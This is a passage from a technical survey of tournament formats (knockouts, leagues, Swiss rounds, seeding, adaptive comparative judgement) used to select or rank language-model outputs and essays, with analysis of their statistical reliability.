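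Smaller values of ε_i and δ_i require more repeats. The limit on comparisons per match grows by a factor of about 1.6 each round, or slightly more because of δ_i, while the number of matches halves. Each round therefore uses fewer comparisons than the one before, and all the later rounds together use only a fixed multiple of the first round's comparisons. This keeps the total at order n/ε² · log(1/δ). The best earlier method for the same problem needed more comparisons by a factor that grew with log n. Falahatgar and colleagues infer from an older lower bound that no algorithm can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor.

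The guarantee requires three assumptions. The first is that comparisons are independent. The second is strong transitivity, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's margin over C is at least as large as the larger of those two margins. The third is that A's margin over C is no larger than the sum of those two margins. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C between 60% and 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model meets both conditions on the margins. Without any such conditions, finding the best of n items can take on the order of n² comparisons.

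Strong transitivity held in only one of the 13 datasets in Kumar's thesis, but Falahatgar and colleagues also prove a version of their result for weaker transitivity. If A's margin over C can be as small as half the larger of the other two margins, for example, the algorithm needs about four times as many comparisons. They also simulated a model that breaks the condition on the sum of the margins. The algorithm found the best of ten items in every run at all but the hardest setting. At that setting, the best item beat the second-best only 50.25% of the time, and the algorithm returned the second-best in 10 of 100 runs.

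In other simulations, an algorithm that had to find the Condorcet winner needed far more comparisons as the weaker items became more alike, because it tried to determine the better item in every pair. Knockout's number of comparisons stayed the same, because it stops comparing a near-tied pair at the limit and advances either item.

The constants are still large. Suppose there are 16 items, every better item beats every worse one 60% of the time, ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.1. Under the algorithm's stopping rule, a first-round match takes roughly 700 comparisons and the whole bracket more than 10,000. That may be practical for comparing whole models, which can answer a new prompt each time. For two fixed outputs, it would mean asking about 700 people to read the same pair. A developer choosing between single outputs can still repeat later matches more often, but would rarely be able to collect enough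 judgments for the guarantee.

### Choosing among a model's own answers

A developer often needs only a correct answer to a question, not the best one, which makes the problem easier. In *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied a knockout in which a language model writes N answers to a question and then judges the matches itself. It compares the two answers in each match K times, and the answer that wins the majority of comparisons advances.

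They assume that each answer is correct with probability at least p_gen, which must be above zero. They also assume that the judge prefers the correct answer with probability at least p_comp, which must be above one half, whenever it compares a correct answer with an incorrect one. Then

P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · exp(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that none of the N answers is correct. The second comes from following any correct answer's path to the final. That path has at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ matches, and the exponential bounds the chance that the majority picks the wrong answer in any one match. If the answer loses to another correct answer, that one takes its place on the path, so a correct answer still advances.

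If each of 16 answers has a 30% chance of being correct and the judge is right 70% of the time, the first term is 0.003. With K = 50, the second term is 0.073, so the final answer is correct at least 92% of the time. This takes 750 comparisons. With K = 5, the second term is above 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. The bound is loose, since at K = 50 the actual chance that a correct answer loses at least one of its four matches is about 0.7%, a tenth of the second term.

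A second theorem by Chen and colleagues is more informative for small budgets. Let p be the chance that an answer entering a round is correct, and q the chance that the match identifies the correct answer when only one of the two is correct. The winner is correct if both answers were correct, or if one was and it won, which gives a probability of

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

With single comparisons (q = 0.7), the chance that a surviving answer is correct rises over four rounds from 30% to 38%, 48%, 58% and 68%. With best-of-five matches, it reaches 89%. The chance of finding the one best output among 16 was lower, at 24% with single comparisons and 49% with best-of-five matches. Finding a correct answer is easier because about five of the 16 are correct, and any of them will do.

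A developer can use the same formula to compare two ways of using a budget. With 64 answers and single comparisons, the final answer is correct 84% of the time after 63 comparisons. With 16 answers and best-of-five matches, it is correct 89% of the time after at most 75 comparisons. Repeats are a slightly better use of the budget here, but the balance depends on how rare correct answers are. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) reports an experiment on ten hard programming problems that a model solved 5% to 20% of the time. The method combined a language model's comparisons using Bradley-Terry scores instead of running a knockout. The best number of candidates grew roughly as the budget to the power of 0.6, so a budget ten times as large was best split among about four times as many candidates, with about two and a half times as much spent on each.

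### When the judge prefers a wrong answer

The theory's weak point is that it requires p_comp to exceed one half for every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, so high average accuracy isn't enough. In *OpenDeepThink*, the language model picked the correct program in 86.2% of 500 pairs from about 60 problems. If it makes the remaining errors consistently, repeating those matches won't correct them.

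Chen and colleagues therefore propose a league instead. Each answer meets several randomly chosen opponents, and the answer with the highest win rate is the output. The win rate estimates an answer's Borda score, so the league can choose a correct answer even if the judge wrongly prefers one particular rival to it.

The league can also fail where the knockout succeeds. In one of their examples, A is the only correct answer and beats both B and C 60% of the time, but B beats C 90% of the time. Most of the model's answers are of type C. B's average win rate is therefore 0.72 and A's is only 0.58, because B beats the weak C answers more often. A league would choose B, while a knockout with enough repeats would choose A.

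The two formats performed about equally well when Chen and colleagues tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The questions have known answers, so scoring didn't depend on a judge's opinion. A mixture of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B wrote the answers and judged the matches. Its accuracy rose from 45% with one answer to 55% with a knockout among 64. The league reached 53% with 16 answers, and four or five opponents per answer were enough to match a full round-robin.

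Majority voting, the usual low-compute alternative, selects the most common final answer. A knockout among eight answers used about 40 model calls and was more accurate than a majority vote over 64 answers. Voting works only when matching answers can be counted, which rules out essays and travel plans.

Chen and colleagues report no error bars because repeating the experiments would have cost too much. A ten-point gain on several hundred questions is unlikely to be chance, but the small differences between league and knockout could be. In new trials on questions where the theory's assumptions seemed to hold, the knockout's accuracy rose from 55% to 80%. The gain was much larger on these questions, which supports the theory.

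Most of the knockouts used K = 4 with ties broken at random, which is no more accurate than K = 3, so the fourth comparison was wasted. Similarly, two comparisons are no better than one. An even number makes sense only if it serves another purpose, such as dividing the comparisons equally between two judges.

### Five formats for training a travel agent

To train a model, a developer needs to know how good the other outputs are as well as which one won. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared five tournament formats for this purpose. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to plan trips using map searches, route planning and train timetables.

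For each request, the model made eight attempts. A larger language model, Qwen3-Max, compared attempts in pairs, reading the reasoning and tool use as well as the final plan. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the two sets of scores were added. The tournament ranked the attempts from 0 (best) to 7, and each attempt received a reward of 1 − rank/7. Training made attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

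Zhang and colleagues chose comparisons because scoring each attempt separately gave a poor signal. As the model improved, its attempts became more alike, and their scores fell within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. The judge's repeated scores for one attempt varied about as much as its scores for different attempts.

Two of the five formats are the round-robin and Swiss rounds. The other three are:

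- Anchor comparison. The model makes one attempt by always choosing the most likely next word. The judge compares the other seven with this "anchor" and never with each other.
- Double elimination. An attempt that loses moves to a second bracket and drops out only after a second defeat. The initial draw is random.
- Seeded single elimination. Anchor comparisons determine the draw for an ordinary knockout.

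| Format | Comparisons for 8 attempts | Mean win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor comparison | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | about 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round-robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The win rate is the share of test requests, excluding ties, on which judges preferred the agent's work to a reference answer from a strong commercial model. The judges were Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4. Before the tournament training, the agent's win rate was 16.4%.

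The seeded bracket came within half a point of the round-robin with half as many comparisons. However, the formats that used fewer comparisons than the round-robin didn't all use the same number. Zhang and colleagues list Swiss rounds as needing N log N comparisons, which would be 24, but the three rounds of four matches they describe total 12. Swiss rounds therefore used two fewer comparisons than the seeded bracket, and anchor comparison used half as many as the bracket.

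### How seeding works

Seeding uses a rough first ranking to keep strong attempts apart in the early rounds. In *ArenaRL* it takes five steps:

1. The judge compares each of the other seven attempts with the anchor, which takes seven comparisons.
2. The algorithm sorts all eight attempts by score. The anchor's score is its average over the seven comparisons.
3. It pairs the highest seed with the lowest, so that seed 1 meets seed 8, 2 meets 7, 3 meets 6 and 4 meets 5. Seeds 1 and 2 are in opposite halves of the bracket and can meet only in the final.
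4. The judge decides the seven matches of the knockout.
5. The algorithm ranks the attempts by how far they got. It separates those that lost in the same round by their scores in all their comparisons, including the seeding ones.

A random draw can badly distort the ranking below the winner, even with a perfect judge. The second-best of eight attempts meets the best in the first round with probability 1/7, and before the final with probability 3/7. If they meet in the first round, the second-best can rank no higher than fifth. Its reward is then at most 0.43, below the group average of 0.5, so training would discourage it. Correct seeding prevents the two from meeting before the final.

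If the goal is only to pick a winner, seeding matters much less. With a perfect judge, the best attempt wins from any position in the draw. Suppose instead that the judge is imperfect, so that the best of eight attempts beats each of three strong rivals 60% of the time and each of four weak ones 90% of the time, while the strong rivals always beat the weak ones. The best attempt then wins the bracket with probability 0.324 under perfect seeding and 0.318 under a random draw. The difference is small because a random draw can match the best attempt with a strong rival in the first round, but it can also make the strong rivals eliminate each other.

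Results from another knockout among eight answers support this. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), several language-model verifiers compare two solutions to a problem, and the majority decides the match. The paper reports that losing a strong candidate early to a difficult draw was rarely a concern in practice.

Double elimination makes the best attempt more likely to win. If the best of eight attempts beats every rival with probability 0.7, it wins a single bracket with probability 0.34 and a double-elimination bracket with probability 0.43, counting a deciding rematch if an unbeaten attempt loses the final. Double elimination takes 14 or 15 comparisons, because each of the other seven attempts must lose twice and the winner may lose once. An ordinary knockout reaches the same 0.43 with at most 13 comparisons if only the semi-finals and the final are best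 of three, so giving every attempt a second chance is no better here than repeating the later matches.

Some researchers deal with unlucky draws by drawing again. *VARCO Arena* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) uses knockouts to rank whole models and draws a new random bracket for each prompt, so bad luck on one prompt tends to cancel out over hundreds of others. This assumes that a model's chance of beating another doesn't depend on the prompt. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) repeats the whole tournament several times on the answers to a single prompt, reshuffling them each time, and adds up the scores. Each repeat needs as many comparisons as the first tournament, whereas seeding in *ArenaRL* only doubles the number needed for one bracket.

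*Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new answer with the best, the median and the worst so far instead of using a bracket. A judge makes these comparisons as soon as the model finishes the answer, so it doesn't have to wait for the slowest answer before starting. The number of comparisons still grows only in proportion to the number of answers.

### How much of the gain comes from seeding

The *ArenaRL* experiment can't separate the effect of seeding from the effect of the format. Zhang and colleagues write that ordinary knockouts are very sensitive to the draw, but none of the five formats they tested was an unseeded single-elimination bracket. Double elimination had a random draw, about the same budget and a win rate 2.3 points lower, but its structure was also different, so the gap doesn't measure seeding alone.

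Besides setting the draw, the anchor comparisons help order attempts that lose in the same round, as four of the eight do in the first round. A fairer test would keep all 14 comparisons and still use them to break ties, but draw the bracket at random. If the win rate stayed near 32.5%, the benefit would come from the extra comparisons rather than the seeded draw.

The differences are also small compared with the likely noise. The test set has 250 requests, and a win rate of about 32% on 250 independent requests has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Averaging over two judges and several criteria reduces this error only partly, because the requests are the same. Training adds more noise, since two runs with identical settings can produce different agents. Zhang and colleagues report one win rate per format, without error bars or repeated training runs.

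The 0.4-point gap between the seeded bracket and the round-robin is therefore too small to show which is better. Even the 4.7-point gap between the seeded bracket and anchor comparison is only suggestive. The seeded bracket did better than the round-robin on two of the five kinds of travel task. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to seeding filtering out noise, but with 50 test requests per task, chance is an equally good explanation.

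Group size affected the win rate much more than the choice of format did. With the seeded bracket, the win rate was 20.8% for groups of two, 32.5% for groups of eight and 41.8% for groups of 16. A seeded bracket for 16 attempts takes 30 comparisons, almost the same as the 28 in a round-robin for eight. With about that many comparisons, a developer would have reached 41.8% with the bracket and 32.9% with the round-robin. This nine-point gap is the paper's best argument for the bracket. Generating twice as many attempts takes more compute, and these figures also come from single training runs, but a gap that large is harder to dismiss as noise.

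### What a win rate says about ranking accuracy

A win rate after training shows whether the agent improved, but not how accurately the format ranked the attempts. Two formats could produce equally good agents even if one made many more mistakes, because training averages over thousands of groups and some mistakes cancel out. Researchers could measure accuracy directly by running every format on the same groups and counting how often each one agrees with the round-robin about which of two attempts is better. Zhang and colleagues call the seeded bracket nearly as accurate as full comparison, but they base this on the win rate.

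The round-robin results reflect only the judge's preferences. Since Qwen3-Max judged both the training and half of the evaluation, an agent that learned its preferences would score well even where people disagreed. Adding Claude Sonnet 4 as an evaluator reduces this problem, although the two models may share some biases. Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' evaluations with human ones and found 73.9% agreement. This suggests that the large gains are real, but it can't confirm differences of two or three points between formats.

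*SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely rankings from a knockout bracket agree with those from a full round-robin. It ranked eight strong models on each of four benchmarks, with a language model as the judge. For each task, one call sorted the eight outputs into rough tiers, and a seeded knockout with seven matches followed. The rankings from this plain bracket had correlations of 0.93, 0.57, 0.93 and 0.83 with the round-robin's (1 is perfect agreement), and the top model was the same on three benchmarks. In the full method, a language model also made the judging checklist more detailed between rounds. This raised the number of calls per task from 8 to about 12, compared with 28 for the round-robin. The correlations rose to between 0.83 and 1.00, and the top model was the same on all four benchmarks.

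The better checklist seems to have mattered at least as much as the bracket. Scoring each output separately also took eight calls per task, and its correlations of 0.95, 0.81, 0.86 and 0.93 were higher on average than the plain bracket's. Each ranking pools the results of many tasks, 162 of them on the coding benchmark, so mistakes in individual brackets tend to cancel out. That helps explain why four complete runs on this benchmark gave almost the same ranking. Someone who runs one bracket to pick one answer can't expect the same stability.

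*Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) compared a knockout's results with human judgments. Three Llama models graded university exam answers and translations in randomly drawn knockouts. In each match the model scored both texts, and a text's final grade was its average score over all its matches. The average correlation with human grades rose from 0.405 when the models graded each text alone to 0.475 with a knockout that judged every pair in both orders, which doubled the number of calls.

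On translations, however, the largest model's correlation with human scores fell from 0.397 to 0.268. Sandan and colleagues suggest that this model could already grade translations well one at a time, and that seeing a rival text only added noise. Exam answers that survived the first round had grades closer to the human ones than answers that lost immediately. The reverse was true of translations, although survivors are more alike in quality, which alone can lower a correlation. A developer who wants grades as well as a winner should therefore check a sample against human grades before replacing individual scores with a bracket.

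## Swiss rounds and adaptive pairing, from simulation to essay marking

Swiss rounds keep every item in the tournament to the end, so they suit a developer who wants to rank a whole pool. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for search in mathematics, uses a typical version with 150 documents and a language model as the judge. The first round pairs documents at random. Before each later round, the program sorts the documents by number of wins, breaking ties at random. Starting from the bottom, it pairs each document with the one closest to it in wins, among those it has not already met. In later rounds, some documents may have no new opponent left and sit out.

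### Why close pairs are informative

If an excellent answer meets a terrible one, the result is almost certain in advance, so the judge's verdict adds little. The Bradley-Terry model makes this precise. If the first item wins with probability p, the comparison provides this much information about the difference between the two scores:

p(1 − p)

The value is greatest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. The gaps below are in logits, the units of Bradley-Terry scores.

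| Gap between scores | Better item wins | Information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.67 | 66% | 0.22 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.15 | 60% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 0.07 | 28% |

The information from an item's comparisons adds up, and the standard error of its score is at best one divided by the square root of the total. After 20 comparisons with equally good opponents, the total is 5 and the standard error is about 0.45. Against opponents 2.5 logits away, it would take about 71 comparisons to reach the same standard error.

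Nobody knows the scores at the start, so Swiss rounds use the number of wins as a substitute. The gain from better pairing is also limited. If the items' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 logits, a random pair provides 0.12 units of information on average, and even perfect pairing would only about double that. If the items are more alike, random pairs are already fairly close and there is less to gain.

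### A simulation with 100 items

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos built the p(1 − p) formula into a Swiss tournament. After a random first round, their method, Swiss InfoGain, favours the pairs with the highest p(1 − p), even if the two items have different records. They compared it with seven other methods on 100 simulated items, measuring the correlation between estimated and true scores.

With about 550 comparisons, both full Swiss methods beat the usual approach of fitting a Bradley-Terry model to random pairs. A hybrid that used random pairs for the first half and Swiss rounds for the second did worse than the usual approach. The round-robins used 4,950 comparisons and reached a correlation of about 0.96. Swiss InfoGain did slightly better, apparently with a ninth as many comparisons.

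The size of that saving is doubtful, because the paper's budget for Swiss InfoGain is about 550 comparisons in the first experiment but averages just under 2,500 in the second. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos use the 2,500 figure for their headline savings, calculating that Swiss InfoGain does as well as repeated round-robins with 83% fewer comparisons and as well as random pairs with 86% fewer.

The information formula also points to the larger budget. With 550 comparisons, each item appears in only 11. Even if every opponent were exactly its equal, the correlation could reach at most about 0.89, by a rough calculation that ignores ties. With 2,500 comparisons, the limit is about 0.97. But three full round-robins, or nearly 15,000 comparisons, should reach about 0.99, so it is hard to see how Swiss InfoGain could match them with 2,500. The pseudocode also doesn't make clear whether the method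 chose pairs using estimated scores or the true ones, which a developer would not have.

The simulated judges also suited the method because they showed the kind of behaviour its pairing rule assumes. They declared a tie a third of the time when two items were equal and less often as the gap grew, and otherwise followed a Bradley-Terry-like rule with independent errors. The experiment therefore supports Swiss pairing at small budgets if judges behave as the model assumes, but it doesn't test how the method performs when judges share biases or make persistent errors.

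Swiss rounds also make judges wait between rounds, whereas a developer can hand out random pairs all at once.

### Tests with language models as judges

*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) tested smaller budgets on real outputs. Nine models wrote jokes for 700 prompts from two benchmarks, and two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, separately judged the jokes in pairs. The pairing program matched models with similar rough running scores. Ajayi and Mitra then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the results, so the rough scores affected only which models were paired.

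| Schedule | Comparisons per prompt | Agreement between the two judges' rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 36 | 0.889 |
| Three Swiss rounds | 12 | 0.861 |
| Two Swiss rounds | 8 | 0.806 |

Agreement here is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings. Nine models make 36 pairs, so the figures mean that the two judges ordered an average of 2, 2.5 and 3.5 pairs differently. Cutting the comparisons by two thirds therefore made very little difference. The top model and the bottom two were the same under every schedule.

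Even on the smaller benchmark, three Swiss rounds still took 3,600 comparisons for nine models, or 800 per model, so the result is weak evidence about pools in which each item gets only ten or twenty comparisons. Two judges can also agree because they share a bias. On 90 difficult pairs, the two language models agreed more with each other (0.505, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than three people did among themselves (0.416).

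*PsychePass* (2026) used four Swiss rounds to rank language models as therapists, again with language models as judges. The rankings closely matched those from a full round-robin and cost about half as much to produce.

Random pairing did surprisingly well in another experiment. In *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025) had language models compare sentences by grammatical acceptability, claims about clinical trials by how well the evidence supported them, and hospital patients by how likely they were to die within 30 days of discharge. They scored the rankings by how often an item with a known positive label ranked above one with a known negative label. Random pairs gave strong results in the early rounds on all three tasks, and the differences between random pairs, Swiss rounds and a third method shrank as the rounds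 went on.

One likely reason is that the early ratings, which started at random, were too noisy to identify close pairs. Another is that the score depended only on separating two groups, so a comparison between two acceptable sentences had no right answer. Swiss pairing tends to produce more such pairs as the ranking improves. Close pairs are the most informative for placing every item on a scale, but a developer who only wants to separate acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones may gain little from them.

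### Marking essays by comparison

Schools and exam boards have more experience of adaptive pairing with human judges. In comparative judgement, examiners compare students' work in pairs, and a program fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results. In adaptive comparative judgement, the program also uses those results to choose the next pairs. The task resembles judging single AI outputs because the texts are fixed, they take time to read, and "better" is partly a matter of opinion.

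Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes an early large trial that a team at Goldsmiths, University of London, ran in 2009. Twenty-eight judges, mostly teachers, compared 357 design portfolios. After four Swiss rounds, the software looked for pairs about 0.67 logits apart, so that the better portfolio would win two times in three. They made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of all possible pairs, and the reported reliability was 0.95, which is very high for a school examination.

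This figure is the scale separation reliability (SSR), the standard measure in the field. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, give the formula as

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD² is the variance of the estimated scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. Estimated scores vary partly because the work differs in quality and partly because of error, so subtracting MSE from SD² should leave the variance that comes from real differences. Dividing the result by SD² gives the share of the variance that comes from those differences. In the portfolio trial, the standard deviation was 4.45 times the typical standard error, so the estimated share was 1 − 1/4.45², or 0.95.

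### How random verdicts can look reliable

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce an SSR above 0.8 from random data. If every verdict is a coin toss, the true reliability is zero, and the variance of the scores should roughly equal the error variance. An SSR of 0.8 means that the score variance was five times the error variance.

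The inflation builds up as follows:

1. In the first round, half the essays win by luck.
2. The program then pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. After three rounds, about an eighth of the essays have three wins and look excellent.
3. These essays now mostly meet each other. Each wins about half of its comparisons, since the verdicts are random. But winning half against highly rated opponents is what a highly rated essay should do, so its score stays high. With random pairs, it would have met average essays, and winning half of those comparisons would have pulled its score back towards the average.
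4. The same happens in reverse at the bottom, so the scores spread out. The top and bottom essays rarely meet, so few results contradict the spread.
5. The standard errors grow much less, because each essay still has many comparisons that appear to be close. SD² rises faster than MSE, and the formula counts the extra spread as real differences.

For example, a standard deviation of 1.5 and a typical standard error of 0.6 give an SSR of 0.84. If pairing doubles the standard deviation to 3 and leaves the error unchanged, the SSR rises to 0.96, even though the ranking is no more accurate.

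Real judges are better than coin tosses, but luck still affects every essay's early record, so the same process operates in a weaker form. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, point out that the Bradley-Terry calculation is the same for adaptive and random pairs, so identical results would give identical scores. The bias arises because adaptive pairing is more likely to produce sets of results that lead to extreme scores.

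Tossing a coin gives a simpler example of this kind of bias. Someone who tosses a fair coin ten times and records the share of heads will get 50% on average. Someone who keeps tossing until the first head and then records the share will get 69% on average. Both calculate the share in the same way, but in the second case the results determine the number of tosses.

### The same essays under adaptive and random pairing

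Alastair Pollitt, who developed adaptive comparative judgement, objected that the simulations did not resemble real judging. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, therefore tested the method with real examiners and 150 English essays by 16-year-olds. The essays averaged about 500 words, roughly the length of a long chatbot answer.

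In the adaptive study, 18 examiners judged each essay about 14 times. Nearly all of them also compared 20 of the essays all against all. A separate group of 16 examiners judged the 150 essays in random pairs, about 13 times each. The reported reliability was 0.97 for the adaptive study, but only 0.82 based on the all-against-all comparisons, and 0.70 for the random pairs.

The fall from 0.97 to 0.82 is the best evidence that inflation occurs with real judges. The gap between 0.82 and 0.70 suggests that adaptive pairing may also have brought a real improvement, although the examiners were different people and the 0.82 depends on a small subset. But the scores from random pairs matched the principal examiner's marks slightly better than the adaptive scores did, both for the same essay and for another essay by the same student. If the adaptive scores were more precise, that didn't bring them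 closer to those marks.

Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed the data and found that the adaptive study had stretched the scale about threefold. The standard deviation of the scores was 4.60 logits with the adaptive data alone and 1.52 with all the data combined. The published reliability was also higher with the adaptive data alone, although adding judgments should make scores more reliable.

By the SSR formula, a reliability of 0.97 with a standard deviation of about 4.6 implies a typical standard error of about 0.8. With the same error and a standard deviation of 1.52, the reliability would be about 0.72. The true reliability is probably somewhat higher, because stretching the scale also inflates the standard errors.

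Kinnear and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference in data from 101 judging sessions. The mean SSR was 0.92 in 19 adaptive sessions and 0.85 in 32 non-adaptive sessions with a similar range of comparisons per item. They attribute the difference to inflation, but since the sessions differed in material and judges, some of it could be a real gain in efficiency.

### What the software developers changed

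Digital Assess, the company behind the Goldsmiths software, also found the problem in its own work. Two panels separately ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays. The reliability was 0.95, but the two sets of rankings correlated at only 0.64. If 95% of the variance had come from real differences that both panels recognised, the correlation should have been about 0.95. In two earlier studies of mathematics work, the correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 were much closer to the SSR of about 0.9. Inflation may have been worse for the essays, or the two panels may have valued different things in them.

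Rangel-Smith and Lynch then tested the software in simulations of 100 items, which Kimbell summarises. Inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. With highly discriminating judges, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability ten rounds earlier than random pairing. They recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 logits between the items in each pair, instead of the original 0.67. They also advised against trusting the SSR before at least 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5, or 12 with a gap of 2.5. RM Education, which later bought the software, adopted these changes in its product RM Compare.

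Bramley told Kimbell that 15 rounds and a gap of 1.5 logits seemed sensible, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worthwhile. Random pairs also give a secure result, but more slowly. Kimbell replied that adaptivity is a matter of degree, and a good algorithm can keep most of the efficiency while limiting the bias.

The information formula suggests that the answer depends on how widely the items differ. Bramley thinks a standard deviation of 1.9 logits is realistic. At that spread, a pair 1.5 logits apart gives only about a fifth more information than a random pair, and a pair 2.5 logits apart gives less. Rangel-Smith and Lynch also considered a standard deviation of 6.6 logits, which they associate with expert judges. Most random pairs would then be lopsided, and a pair 1.5 logits apart would give about three and a half times as much information as a random one. But the wide spreads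 reported from adaptive sessions are weak evidence that items really differ this much, because adaptive pairing itself inflates the estimated spread.

AI outputs from very weak and very strong models may differ enough in quality for adaptive pairing to save many comparisons. Several answers from one model to the same question usually differ less, so random pairs may be nearly as good. An earlier meta-analysis of non-adaptive sessions, which Kinnear and colleagues cite, found that each item needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Since each comparison involves two outputs, judging 100 outputs would take 500 to 700 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90.

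### Correcting the scores

Hamilton and Tawn think adaptive pairing is worth keeping and that better estimation can remove most of the bias. Researchers already add a small penalty when they fit the model, because an essay that wins every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score. The most common penalty depends only on each essay's own win rate. Hamilton and Tawn prefer one that treats every essay as if it had won and lost a small fraction of a comparison against every other essay. These imaginary results link the top and bottom of the scale directly, which adaptive pairing rarely does.

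They simulated 100 items with a true standard deviation of 2 logits and 20 comparisons per item. All four penalties they tried worked well with random pairs, but only the preferred one gave roughly the right spread with Swiss rounds. The results for the real essays were similar:

| Standard deviation of the essay scores | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common penalty | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
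| Preferred penalty, weaker setting (0.3) | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Preferred penalty, stronger setting (0.5) | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The weaker setting removed most of the stretching. The stronger one brought the adaptive scores into line with the combined data but compressed the scores from random pairs too much. The right setting therefore depends on how adaptive the pairing was and how widely the items differ, and a developer won't know in advance how widely they differ.

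Hamilton and Tawn also propose a bootstrap correction, which estimates the bias from simulated repeats of the assessment and then removes it. It worked well in simulations with several distributions of scores. They couldn't apply it to the real essays because the details of the pairing algorithm were unavailable, so a developer who may want this correction needs an exact record of how the program chose pairs.

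### Checking whether judges agree

Split-half checks measure agreement between judges more directly. The researcher randomly divides the judges into two groups, fits separate scores to each group's comparisons and correlates the two sets of scores. Kinnear and colleagues repeated this 100 times for each session and took the median. Across the 101 sessions, the typical split-half correlation was 0.79, compared with an SSR of 0.91.

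Part of this gap exists because each half uses only half the data. A standard correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, turns a split-half correlation of ρ into 2ρ/(1 + ρ), which raises 0.79 to 0.88. Its usual justification applies to tests with separate questions, but Kinnear and colleagues found that the corrected values were closer to the SSR in non-adaptive sessions. For such sessions, they recommend aiming for an SSR of at least 0.8, because 32 of the 35 simulated half-panels that reached this level also had a split-half correlation above 0.7.

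In an adaptive session, the two halves aren't fully independent, because the program uses both groups' earlier answers to choose the pairs. A stricter test is to have a second panel judge the same items in a separate session, though this doubles the cost. This kind of test exposed the problem with the International Baccalaureate essays. RM Education defends its current software partly with split-half results. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, for example, cites a study of spoken language tests in which strong split-half results accompanied a high SSR.

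An option that takes fewer judgments is to reserve some comparisons for random pairs throughout the session and leave them out when fitting the scores. If the fitted scores of two outputs are 3 logits apart, the higher one should win about 95% of the time. If it wins only 82% of the random comparisons with that gap, the real difference is about 1.5 logits and the fitted scale has doubled it. Vitello and Bramley's all-against-all comparisons served a similar purpose. Starting with random pairs and then switching to close ones is not enough, since the adaptive essay study did this gradually and still reported 0.97. The operators of Chatbot Arena face a related problem when they draw conclusions from votes on adaptively chosen pairs.

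More comparisons don't always raise low agreement. In three of the sessions that Kinnear and colleagues analysed, members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas. The SSR stayed below 0.8 even with more than 100 comparisons per item, probably because people like different things. Preferences about the tone or style of a chatbot's answer could produce the same pattern.

### Agreement on the wrong qualities

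A second panel can also share the first panel's bias. *Beyond reliability* (Egelandsdal and Færstad, 2026) used RM Compare to reassess 107 law exams at a Norwegian university. Nine experienced examiners made 90 comparisons each, or about 15 per exam. The SSR was 0.85 for one course and 0.89 for the other. More than 90% of the new grades were within one grade of the original, but fewer than half matched it exactly.

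The original grades are an imperfect standard, since a single examiner had usually set them, and some of the mismatches arose from where the course coordinators drew the grade boundaries. But when experts reviewed exams on which the two methods disagreed, they found that examiners making comparisons had often favoured clear structure and readability over deeper legal reasoning. The examiners' comments and short judging times also suggested this.

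The exams were 1,000 to 4,000 words long, and judges who must read two for every decision have a strong incentive to skim. AI developers create the same incentive when they ask people to compare long reports or large code changes. Adaptive pairing may make the problem worse because it favors close pairs, which need the most careful reading. A developer could check for skimming by having experts judge a sample of the same pairs without time pressure and counting how often the verdict changes.

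## Choosing response pairs to train a reward model

Suppose 30 language models have each answered the same 60,000 prompts. A reward model has to generalise to new responses, so a developer training one might pay for a single comparison on each prompt instead of searching for the best response to a few prompts. Each prompt has 435 possible pairs of responses, and the most useful pair for training may not include the best response.

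### Asking where reward models disagree

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed. They were training software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They trained each reward model on a different random sample of the comparisons. They then drew a large number of candidate pairs, had every reward model predict the preferred clip, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

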